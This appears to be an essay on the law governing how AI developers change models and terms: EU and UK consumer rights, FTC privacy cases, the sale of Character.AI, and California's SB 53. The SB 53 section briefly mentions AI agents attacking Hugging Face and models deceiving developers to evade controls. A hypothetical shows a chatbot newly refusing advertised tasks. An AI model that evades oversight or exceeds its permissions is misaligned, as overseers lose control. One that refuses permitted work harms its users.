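An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% will pass this test about 98% of the time, and one with a true failure rate of 1% will still pass about 7% of the time. A hospital that finds this too risky could require more trials or allow fewer failures, but allowing fewer failures in the same number of trials would also reject more good agents. The hospital should keep the exact prompts secret, because a supplier that had them could train the agent to pass. It should also ask for compensation for serious individual failures, since a test can't rule out one disastrous deletion.

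The supplier will object most to the cost and risk of keeping an old configuration running. The exception for urgent fixes deals with security faults, and the 180-day limit restricts the cost, but the supplier will still want to charge for the service. A hospital may find it worth paying for, but a customer on a $20 plan will have no chance to negotiate for it.

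## European and British rights when a digital service changes

European Union law gives every consumer weaker versions of some of the protections that a hospital would have to negotiate. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, has applied since January 2022 through each member state's national law, and developers can't exclude it in their terms. It protects people acting outside their trade or profession, so somebody who buys a coding agent for work isn't covered unless national law goes further.

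### What the service has to match

A digital service must have the features and quality described in the contract. It must also be as good as a consumer can reasonably expect of that type of service, even if the contract promises less. Public statements, including those by companies further up the supply chain, help determine what a consumer can reasonably expect. Someone who buys a tutoring app built on GPT-6 might therefore be able to rely on OpenAI's advertising for GPT-6. The seller can avoid being held to such a statement only by showing that it couldn't have known of the statement, that the statement had been corrected before the purchase, or that the statement couldn't have influenced the buyer.

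A model spec is also a public statement, and an entire-agreement clause wouldn't stop it from counting. But the statement has to concern specific characteristics of the service, and it only helps establish what a consumer can reasonably expect. OpenAI's disclaimer lowers that expectation for most of the Model Spec, so the company's promise about system messages and objectivity is a better basis for a claim.

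Selling a chatbot "as is" doesn't remove these duties. A developer can go below the normal standard only if it tells the consumer about the particular shortfall at sign-up and the consumer accepts it separately, for example by ticking a box. Occasional mistakes are normal for chatbots, though, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily a breach.

A subscription has to meet the standard for as long as it runs. If the developer offered a trial version beforehand, the paid service also has to match the trial.

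### The conditions for a change

Developers remain free to make changes that keep the service up to standard, such as security fixes. For changes that go further, the European Parliament and Council set four conditions in Article 19:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The consumer pays nothing extra.
3. The developer explains the change clearly.
4. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the developer gives reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The notice covers what will change, when, and the right to leave.

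The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The developer can avoid this by letting the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost. The developer decides whether to offer that option, so subscribers cannot insist on keeping an old model.

The directive's examples of valid reasons are a new technical environment, a growing number of users and "other important operational reasons". OpenAI's terms for European users have listed the usual course of developing its services among the reasons for changes, which would cover almost any new model. If courts accept that reason as valid, the first condition will do little to restrain developers.

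### Services paid for with personal data

The directive also covers people who pay nothing but give the developer personal data, unless the developer uses that data only to supply the service or meet legal requirements. It therefore probably covers someone whose conversations with a free chatbot are used to train later models. If that person switches training off and the developer has no other use for the data, they may not be covered, so protecting their privacy could weaken their contract rights.

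Free users can't get a price reduction, so the directive lets them end the contract even over a minor fault. This right adds little for users who could have closed their accounts anyway. Data protection law, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), separately governs what happens to their data.

### A chatbot that starts refusing

Suppose Marta, who lives in Madrid, pays €240 on January 1 for a year's subscription to a chatbot. The developer advertises that the chatbot explains medical test results and drafts letters to landlords. On July 1 the developer replaces the model without notice, and the new one refuses both tasks.

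Marta has to show that the service falls short. A copy of the advertisement and dated records of the chatbot's refusals would be good evidence. She should repeat each request, since a model may refuse once and comply the next time. Without the advertisement, she would have to show that chatbots of this type normally do what hers refuses to do, perhaps by making the same requests to rival chatbots.

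The user doesn't have to prove when the fault arose or how the developer caused it. For a subscription, the developer has to prove that the service met the standard during the period in dispute. This rule helps users a great deal with silent updates, which they can rarely prove.

The developer could argue that the advertisement promised general help and that competing chatbots refuse the same requests. If a new law forbids unlicensed medical advice, it could argue that the change was needed to keep the service lawful. It could also argue that the effect was minor. A court would judge that by the nature and purpose of the service, not by Marta's disappointment. She has a stronger case than someone who missed GPT-4o's warmth, because she lost two advertised functions. A valid reason in the contract wouldn't be enough for the developer, because it gave her no notice.

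If Marta wins, the developer first gets a chance to fix the service within a reasonable time. It wouldn't have to restore the old model if a new system prompt made the current one do the tasks. If the developer refuses, or the cost of a fix would be disproportionate, she can choose a lower price or end the contract. The table assumes that the lost tasks made up 40% of the subscription's value.

| Outcome | What Marta gets |
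|---|---|
| The developer restores the tasks | The service she paid for, with no refund |
| She keeps the new model at a reduced price | €48 (six months × €20 × 40%) |
| She ends the contract on September 30 because of the breach | €120: €60 for July to September and €60 prepaid for October to December |
| The developer had met all four conditions, and she leaves on July 31 | €100 prepaid for August to December |

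National law may also let her claim compensation, such as the fee she paid a lawyer to write the letter instead. Few people would go to court over these sums, but a 2020 directive on representative actions lets approved consumer organizations seek refunds for many people at once.

The right to leave helps monthly subscribers less, since they can cancel anyway. It is also the wrong remedy for people who have come to depend on a model.

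### Clauses that reserve a free right to change

An older law, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, covers terms that consumers had no chance to negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a seller alter the contract without a valid reason stated in it, or alter the product's characteristics without a valid reason. Anthropic would have trouble enforcing the no-notice clause in its general consumer terms against a European consumer.

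An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that national courts may not rewrite it into a fair one. A developer that claims too much freedom to change its service could therefore lose its contractual right to change it at all, and would then fail the first condition of Article 19. California courts are often more forgiving of such clauses.

The Court of Justice considered the right to leave in *RWE Vertrieb* (2013), a case about German gas contracts that let the supplier raise prices. It held that customers must be able to use a right to terminate in practice, which they can't if market conditions prevent them from changing supplier. A chatbot subscriber with access to rival services is in a better position than a gas customer with no other supplier. But a subscriber who can't move two years of conversations to a rival could argue that the right to leave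 is only formal.

### Rulings and regulators so far

In the best-known dispute over a changed subscription, Amazon emailed Prime Video customers in Germany in early 2024 to say that it would start showing advertisements unless they paid €2.99 more a month. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued, and in December 2025 a Munich court held that the email was misleading, because neither Amazon's terms nor the law entitled it to make the change on its own. The ruling was open to appeal. A developer that moved subscribers to a worse model and charged extra for the old one would be doing something similar. It couldn't use the exception for letting customers keep the old service, because that applies only if they can keep it for free.

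Italy's competition authority has applied consumer law to an AI service, though the case concerned warnings rather than a changed model. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had told users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law, after the company made binding commitments, which the authority could enforce, to improve its warnings to users.

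### Britain

The Digital Content Directive does not bind the United Kingdom, which left the EU before member states had to apply it. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that people pay for must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. If the contract lets the seller modify the content, the modified version must still meet those standards. The act has no equivalent of Article 19's notice and 30-day right to leave. If Marta lived in Britain, she could ask for a repair and then a price reduction, but she generally couldn't end the contract over the fault. These rules mostly don't cover people who provide only their data in exchange for a service.

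A court might instead treat a chatbot as a service, which the seller must provide with reasonable care and skill. This would help users in one way, because a seller's written statement about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. A customer who chose ChatGPT because of a promise in the Model Spec could argue that the promise is part of the contract. The act also has a list of potentially unfair terms, much like the EU's.

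Public enforcement is stronger. Ashurst's *Mind the nudge* explains that the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforce consumer law directly, whereas it previously had to go to court. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine a company up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum fine is £1 billion, regardless of the number of violations. The CMA opened its first eight investigations under these powers in November 2025. They concerned online pricing and sales tactics, and none involved an AI developer.

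The CMA has also published guidance for businesses that use AI agents, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent does and should fix unlawful behavior quickly, for example by refining prompts. The guidance has no statutory force, according to Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers*. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* expects new UK rules on subscription contracts in spring 2027, including a duty to send renewal reminders.

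### When a changed model causes injury

These contract rules mainly deal with services that are worse than promised. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with unsafe products, and an injured person can use it without a contract with the maker. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. AI systems and software, including software used over the internet, count as products.

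Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. The new directive rules out this defence if the defect came from an update within their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. If an update makes a safe model dangerous, the developer can't defend itself with tests it ran before the update. It also can't use its terms to cap compensation. Courts can order it to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses.

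The directive's main limit is the kinds of damage it covers:

| What happens after an update | Can the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| A user suffers physical injury or medically recognized psychological harm | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| An agent deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes |
| An agent deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the data is used for professional purposes |
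| A subscriber loses a day's work | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A chatbot reveals private information or discriminates | Not for that alone, though other laws may apply |

Harmful advice could be the hardest case. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but in *Krone-Verlag* (2021) the Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise does not treat information as a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is only information. The injured user could reply that the defect lies in the software that generated the answer, which seems the better argument when an update has removed a safeguard.

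It is also unclear how the starting date applies to a chatbot launched in 2022 and updated ever since. Developers will probably argue that the older, narrower directive still governs it, and users will probably reply that a substantially modified model is a new product.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that the main reason for this change is enforcement, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some widespread violations.

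Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a decision that the law protects. This clarification would help existing subscribers, because a developer that misled them about a new model could break the rules even if none of them bought anything new.

The proposal also has rules for AI agents that make contracts for consumers, such as shopping agents. Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the first time users run such an agent, they would have to choose whether it asks them about every contract, only certain kinds, or none. They could change the setting at any time, and the company would have to confirm their choice in a form they can keep. This is close to asking every Claude Code user to choose a permission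 mode with none preselected, although the rule wouldn't cover an agent that only edits code.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much work to users. Her criticism has some merit for agents, because a choice the user makes at first use gives little protection if the company later changes how the agent interprets a setting.

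The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, so any of this could change. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, comment on a proposal that would be fully binding by 2030 on the current timetable.

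## Privacy terms and data already collected

European consumer law lets subscribers leave when a service changes, but they can't take back the conversations a developer already holds. US regulators have a firmer rule for that data, and since 2004 the FTC has treated it as unlawful for a company to collect information under one promise and then quietly use it in a way the promise ruled out.

### Gateway Learning

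Gateway Learning sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products to parents. Its website collected their names, addresses and purchases, along with their children's ages and genders. Its privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or loan this information without a customer's explicit consent. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004), Gateway began renting the information to marketers without that consent in April 2003. On June 20 it posted a new policy that permitted sharing, without pointing out the change, and kept renting out information collected under the old one. It stopped around July 1, having earned about $4,608.

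The FTC accused Gateway of deceiving customers by breaking two promises, one not to share their data and another to notify them of material changes. It also charged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Parents couldn't avoid this injury because they had already handed over the information.

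A company can usually fix a mismatch between its policy and its conduct by rewriting the policy, and after June 20 Gateway's posted policy did permit sharing. Under the FTC's unfairness charge, though, the new wording could cover only data that Gateway collected after posting it.

The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) required Gateway to get customers' opt-in consent before sharing the older data or applying any later material change to information it already held. Gateway's policy had offered only an opt-out. The order also required Gateway to give up the $4,608 and to keep dated copies of its privacy statements for five years. Gateway settled without admitting that it had broken the law, so no court ruled on the theory, and the order bound only Gateway.

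### Facebook and Everalbum

The FTC used the same theory against Facebook, a much larger company. In December 2009 Facebook changed its site so that information some users had set as private, such as their friend lists, became public. The FTC charged that applying this change to existing information was unfair. Its 2012 order required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed.

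That order exposed Facebook to fines for future violations. In 2019 the FTC accused the company of breaking it, partly by misleading users about whether apps could collect their data through their friends. It also charged that Facebook had targeted advertising using phone numbers people gave for account security. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the year before, and accepted a stricter order with an outside assessor. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the settlement too weak.

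The Everalbum case extended the remedy to AI models. Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos, and told users it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts. According to Millar and Marshall, the FTC alleged that the company did not do so until at least October 2019. Between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum allegedly combined photos it had kept with millions from public sources. It used the results to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses.

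Everalbum settled in 2021, neither admitting nor denying the charges. It had to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and, as JOLT Digest explains, all models and algorithms developed "in any part" with users' biometric information. Earlier orders had often let companies keep what they built. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) gives the example of Google and YouTube, which kept technology trained on data they had allegedly collected from children illegally. In 2019, the FTC had ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to destroy algorithms, but the firm was already bankrupt.

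Taking back Gateway's rental income removed its profit from the breach. When a company trains a model on data it had no right to use, most of the profit comes from the model, so deleting only the data would leave the company better off for having broken its promise. Deleting a frontier model may be too drastic, though. If a small share of the training data came from improperly used chats, the developer would lose far more than it gained from them. The FTC does not appear to have ordered any company to delete a general-purpose chatbot's model.

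### The FTC's 2024 posts

In January 2024 FTC staff applied these precedents to "model-as-a-service" companies, which host models for other businesses and the public. Staff warned that a company could break the law by secretly training on customers' data after promising not to, whether it had made the promise in its terms, an advertisement or an online marketplace. They also noted that the FTC had previously required companies to delete models.

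A second post, the FTC's *AI (and other) Companies*, followed on February 13, subtitled "Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive". *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024), from Consumer Finance Monitor, quotes the FTC's warning against adopting looser data practices, such as using data for AI training, and announcing them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment". In 2023, the FTC had acted against 1Health, a genetic testing company that had rewritten its policy to allow wider sharing of data it already held.

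The FTC's leadership changed in 2025, and the agency removed some of its earlier posts on AI. *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source* (Bellan, 2025) lists three deleted posts, neither of the two on privacy among them. The January post was still on the FTC's website in July 2026, and the agency still listed the February post in May 2026. Leaving a post online is weak evidence that the current commissioners agree with it. But the posts only restated how the FTC had applied the law, so deleting them would not change the law. The agency's October 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly also covered privacy policies.

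### Anthropic's change to chat training

Before August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only in limited cases, such as when a user sent feedback or its safety systems flagged a conversation. It had also announced a default retention period of 30 days in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*.

On August 28, 2025, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic announced that it would train on the chats and coding sessions of Free, Pro and Max users who allowed it. The change did not apply to business, government, education or API customers under its commercial terms. The main changes for consumers were these:

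| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | No, with limited exceptions | Yes, if the user leaves the setting on |
| Retention | 30 days by default | Five years with training on; 30 days with it off |
| Old chats | Covered by the earlier terms | Excluded unless the user resumes them |
| Deleted chats | Deleted | Excluded from future training |

Anthropic notified existing users through a pop-up in the app. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note from mid-September, gives September 28 as the deadline for choosing. Anthropic's announcement is still dated August 28 but now gives October 8. After the deadline, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude, but they could refuse training and keep their accounts.

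Anthropic gave users much better notice than Gateway did, and let them choose before the new use began. The design of the choice was weaker. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes a prominent "Accept" button above a smaller training switch that was already on. Anyone who clicked the button without noticing the switch agreed to training and to having their chats kept about 60 times as long. In the organ donation experiment, presetting the answer to yes nearly doubled the rate of agreement. Anthropic could have left both options blank and made users pick one, though it would have collected less data.

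The treatment of old chats mostly follows *Gateway*, since Anthropic excluded conversations from training if nobody reopened them. Training on resumed chats is harder to justify. A person might return to a long conversation about a divorce to ask one more question, and so make the earlier messages available for training too, even though they wrote those messages under the old terms. A cleaner rule would have exempted everything written before the user made a choice, although splitting conversations by date would be more work and would make the data less useful.

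Claude users can switch training off later, but this protects only future conversations. According to ICAI, they can't withdraw data that Anthropic has already used, so it matters when they opt out.

### How other companies changed course

Other companies have moved in both directions, and they have treated older data very differently:

| Company and date | Change | Treatment of older data |
|---|---|---|
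| OpenAI, March 2023 | Stopped training on API customers' data unless they opted in | New rule covered data sent from March 1 |
| Google, July 2023 | Widened its policy on training with public web data to cover AI models such as Bard | Covered public pages of any age |
| Zoom, August 2023 | Promised not to train AI on customers' calls and chats, after protests over new terms | Promise covered all such content |
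| X, 2024 | Trained Grok on users' public posts unless they opted out | Agreed to stop using EU posts from May 7 to August 1 after Ireland's regulator went to court |
| Meta, May 2025 | Began training on European adults' public posts unless they objected | Included old posts |

VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* cites the Google change to argue that the FTC's warning came late. Google's case differs from Anthropic's because people who publish on the open web haven't confided in Google. They may have had no agreement with the company, in which case it broke no earlier promise to them.

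Zoom is the clearest case of public pressure working. It changed its terms in March 2023, but the protests began only when people noticed the wording in August. The company then rewrote the terms twice within days. Its business customers could switch to a competitor fairly easily, which probably made their complaints more effective than those of a Facebook user with years of posts.

### Purpose limitation in Europe

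The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts how a company uses personal data whether or not the company has made a promise. Under its purpose limitation rule, an organization must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later use it in a way incompatible with them. A regulator judges compatibility by how closely the purposes are related, the context in which people gave the data, how sensitive it is, the likely consequences, and any safeguards. The organization must also tell people about the new purpose before using their data for it.

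Belgium's data protection authority applied this rule in 2019. A couple's architect had emailed their local mayor about a property matter and copied the couple in. The day before the municipal election, the mayor used the couple's addresses to send them campaign messages. The authority held that electioneering was incompatible with the purpose for which he had received the addresses, and fined him €2,000 without requiring proof that he had promised not to send such messages.

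Training is a harder case because a developer can argue that improving a chatbot is closely related to running it, while a user can reply that nobody expects a request for medical advice to become training material. Consent would settle the matter, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a box ticked in advance isn't valid consent. A training setting that is on by default has the same weakness. Developers can avoid needing consent by relying on their "legitimate interests", as Meta did. In May 2025, a German consumer organization asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta's plan, but the court refused in an urgent ruling.

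The European rule is broader than the American one because it applies even without a promise. It is also more flexible, since a company can sometimes reuse old data without anyone's agreement. The remedies may end up similar. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, notes that the European Data Protection Board has identified deleting a model as a possible response to unlawful use of personal data.

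### When a court overrides a promise to delete

A court may also force a developer to depart from its privacy terms. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, because the plaintiffs feared losing evidence. OpenAI normally removed chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, but during the following months it kept copies of chats deleted by people on the free, Plus, Pro and Team plans.

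OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge ruled against it in June. Its duty to preserve newly deleted data ended that September, but it still had to keep some of the data it had already saved. The court later required it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the lawsuit.

OpenAI hadn't broken its word, since its policy allowed it to keep data when the law required. Courts need such powers, because otherwise a company could promise customers that it would delete their data, then use the promise as an excuse for destroying evidence. But the order didn't cover API customers with zero data retention agreements, because OpenAI wasn't storing their chats. For highly sensitive conversations, a promise not to keep the data protects customers better than a promise to delete it later.

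### Privacy promises in bankruptcy

If a developer fails, its users' conversations may be among the most valuable things it has left to sell. Toysmart, an online toy store mostly owned by Disney, had promised never to share customers' information with third parties. It closed in 2000 and advertised its customer list for sale. The FTC sued, then agreed to a settlement that would have let Toysmart sell the list only along with the whole business, to a buyer in a related market. The buyer would have had to follow the old privacy policy and get customers' opt-in consent for material changes. Many states objected that even this sale would break the original promise, and the court did not approve the settlement. In 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

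In response, Congress changed bankruptcy law in 2005. If a company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal information to outsiders, the company can sell that information only in a way consistent with the policy, or after a court has considered the sale with the help of a consumer privacy ombudsman. The court must also find that no one has shown that the sale would violate other laws. The rule applies to the policy in effect on the day the bankruptcy begins, so a company that expects to fail can weaken its policy first.

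23andMe, a genetic testing company with about 15 million customers, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer customer data in a bankruptcy sale. More than two dozen states sued to require each customer's express consent, and about 1.9 million customers asked the company to delete their data. The judge approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, which agreed to follow that policy and honor deletion requests. So customers kept much of what the company had promised, partly because the winning bidder was willing to accept those terms.

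### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Users have talked with its "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The proposed asset sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

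Character.AI's privacy policy said "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, 2026), but it also permitted a transfer if the company itself was sold. The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on July 1 while looking for a buyer (Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026). It wanted the company to produce earlier versions and explain how it had told users about changes. On the *Gateway* theory, the promise in force in 2024 should still apply to a chat from 2024, so the court would need those versions to know what that promise was.

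The company's chatbot added to the confusion by telling people who asked that it would not share anything from their conversations without their explicit permission. Few users would guess that the policy overrode this assurance.

The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million. The signed contract required a court order letting the data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", and Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about user privacy would expire when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the buyer would have no duty to follow the old privacy policy or to honor requests to delete data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

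At the auction, the same bidder won with an offer of more than $32 million. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that chat histories would move with the platform so that users could keep their accounts and characters. It also said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would be transferred. Letting users keep their chats is a fair argument for a sale, since many adults would be upset to lose years of conversations. Asking each adult for permission would protect those who would rather have their chats deleted, but people who missed the request might lose theirs. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

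Excluding minors' accounts doesn't remove what Character.AI's models may have learned from them. The company acknowledges that it trains on users' interactions, and the buyer would get its models too. The states therefore also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing the Everalbum order and a 2022 order against Kurbo, a weight-loss program that had collected children's data. Kentucky, which sued Character.AI in January, had also accused it of "retroactively repurposing user data" to adjust its model, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*.

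### Why the rule only partly covers behavior

The *Gateway* rule works because collected data is a fixed record with a date. A court can identify the record, find the policy in force when the customer supplied it, and order the company to leave it alone or delete it. The company can still adopt a new policy for new data.

A chatbot's behavior is a continuing service. If a developer promises in June that its model won't flatter users, and replaces the model in September, the new model's October answers didn't exist when the developer made the promise, so the developer has no stored answers from June to misuse. Keeping the service unchanged for existing users would mean running the old model for them indefinitely. A developer that released a new version every month would have 36 versions to maintain after three years.

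The unfairness test also favors developers who change a model's behavior more than companies that change the privacy terms for data they already hold. Gateway's customers couldn't take back their addresses, but a chatbot user who learns of a change can usually stop before asking the next question. This argument is weaker if the developer changes the model silently, or if the user has built a business around it.

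| | Promise about collected data | Promise about future behavior |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Records that already exist | Answers and actions still to come |
| Which version applies | The one in force at collection | Often disputed |
| Cost of honoring the old promise | Keeping or deleting data separately | Running an old model or setting |
| Can users avoid the change? | No, the company has the data | Often, if they know and can leave |
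| Natural remedy | Opt-in consent, or deletion | Notice, a transition period, or a refund |

The permissions users give an agent are more like the data they hand over than like the model's ordinary behavior. Suppose someone connects an email account to an agent that asks before sending anything. They grant that access on a specific date and for a known scope, as they would when giving a company their address. If the developer later lets the agent send messages without asking, it uses an old permission for something the user never agreed to. The *Gateway* reasoning therefore adds a legal argument for asking users to consent again in such cases, though it gives little support to someone who just preferred last year's model.

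The charge that Gateway broke its promise to notify customers applies even more directly to AI developers, because a promise to notify doesn't require the developer to keep anything unchanged. OpenAI has committed to be open about significant changes to its models' behavior in consumer products. If it made such a change secretly, the FTC could bring much the same charge it brought in 2004, and OpenAI could comply by announcing the change while keeping the new model.

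## Laws that hold developers to their own published documents

OpenAI voluntarily promised to be open about changes in its models' behavior, and it could withdraw that promise at any time. By contrast, since January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Each developer writes its own rules, including how safe its models must be, and the law penalizes it for breaking them.

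Regulators have used this approach before. Since 1997, US seafood processors have had to identify where their products could become unsafe, write a plan for controlling those hazards and follow it, because no single plan would suit both a tuna cannery and an oyster packer. The case for doing the same with AI is at least as strong, since legislators can't know which tests will matter for next year's models. The drawback is that the company decides how much to promise.

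### What SB 53 requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million shortly before passing the bill and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

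Computing power is a rough measure of danger. A developer that found a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model and stay under the threshold. From January 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but it can't change them itself.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its weights, and the risks of models it uses internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer could apparently satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it consults them "where appropriate."

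The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping control. The law doesn't cover most of what is in a model spec, such as flattery, political objectivity and conversations about self-harm.

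When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. Readers can therefore connect the framework to a particular model, which they often can't do with OpenAI's Model Spec.

If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't have to get approval or give advance notice. The law also doesn't require it to keep the old version online, so the public still depends on outside archives for earlier versions.

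SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

### Penalties and who can sue

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The smallest company that counts as a large developer earns that much in less than 18 hours. The total could be higher if a court counted several violations, but the statute has no rule for counting them.

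Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties. The office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The office will need them because a published framework shows little about what happens inside a company.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's duty to report that attack probably depended on another part of the definition, which covers models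 that deceive their developer to get around its controls and materially increase catastrophic risk.

Employees are the other source. A developer can't punish staff responsible for managing these risks for reporting a violation to the attorney general, and staff who suffer retaliation can sue. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who knows the company skipped a required test could be more useful to the state than many outside tests.

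Private plaintiffs may also be able to use the Unfair Competition Law, on which California based its own suit against OpenAI. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under this law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court order, not penalties. California courts have let private plaintiffs sue under this law over violations of statutes that the plaintiffs couldn't enforce directly. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the statute also preserves remedies under other laws, so it may leave room for such a suit. Plaintiffs must still show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can meet this test if it had to divert staff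 time to respond to the conduct it is suing over.

### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendments, which brought the act closer to SB 53, on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will then have to implement, publish and follow safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so a California company can't avoid it by having no office in the state.

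New York's penalties resemble California's, with a cap of $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The two laws differ more in who administers them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking and enforcement powers for New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department may be able to set rules for how specific a framework has to be, while California's attorney general can sue over a vague one.

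### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

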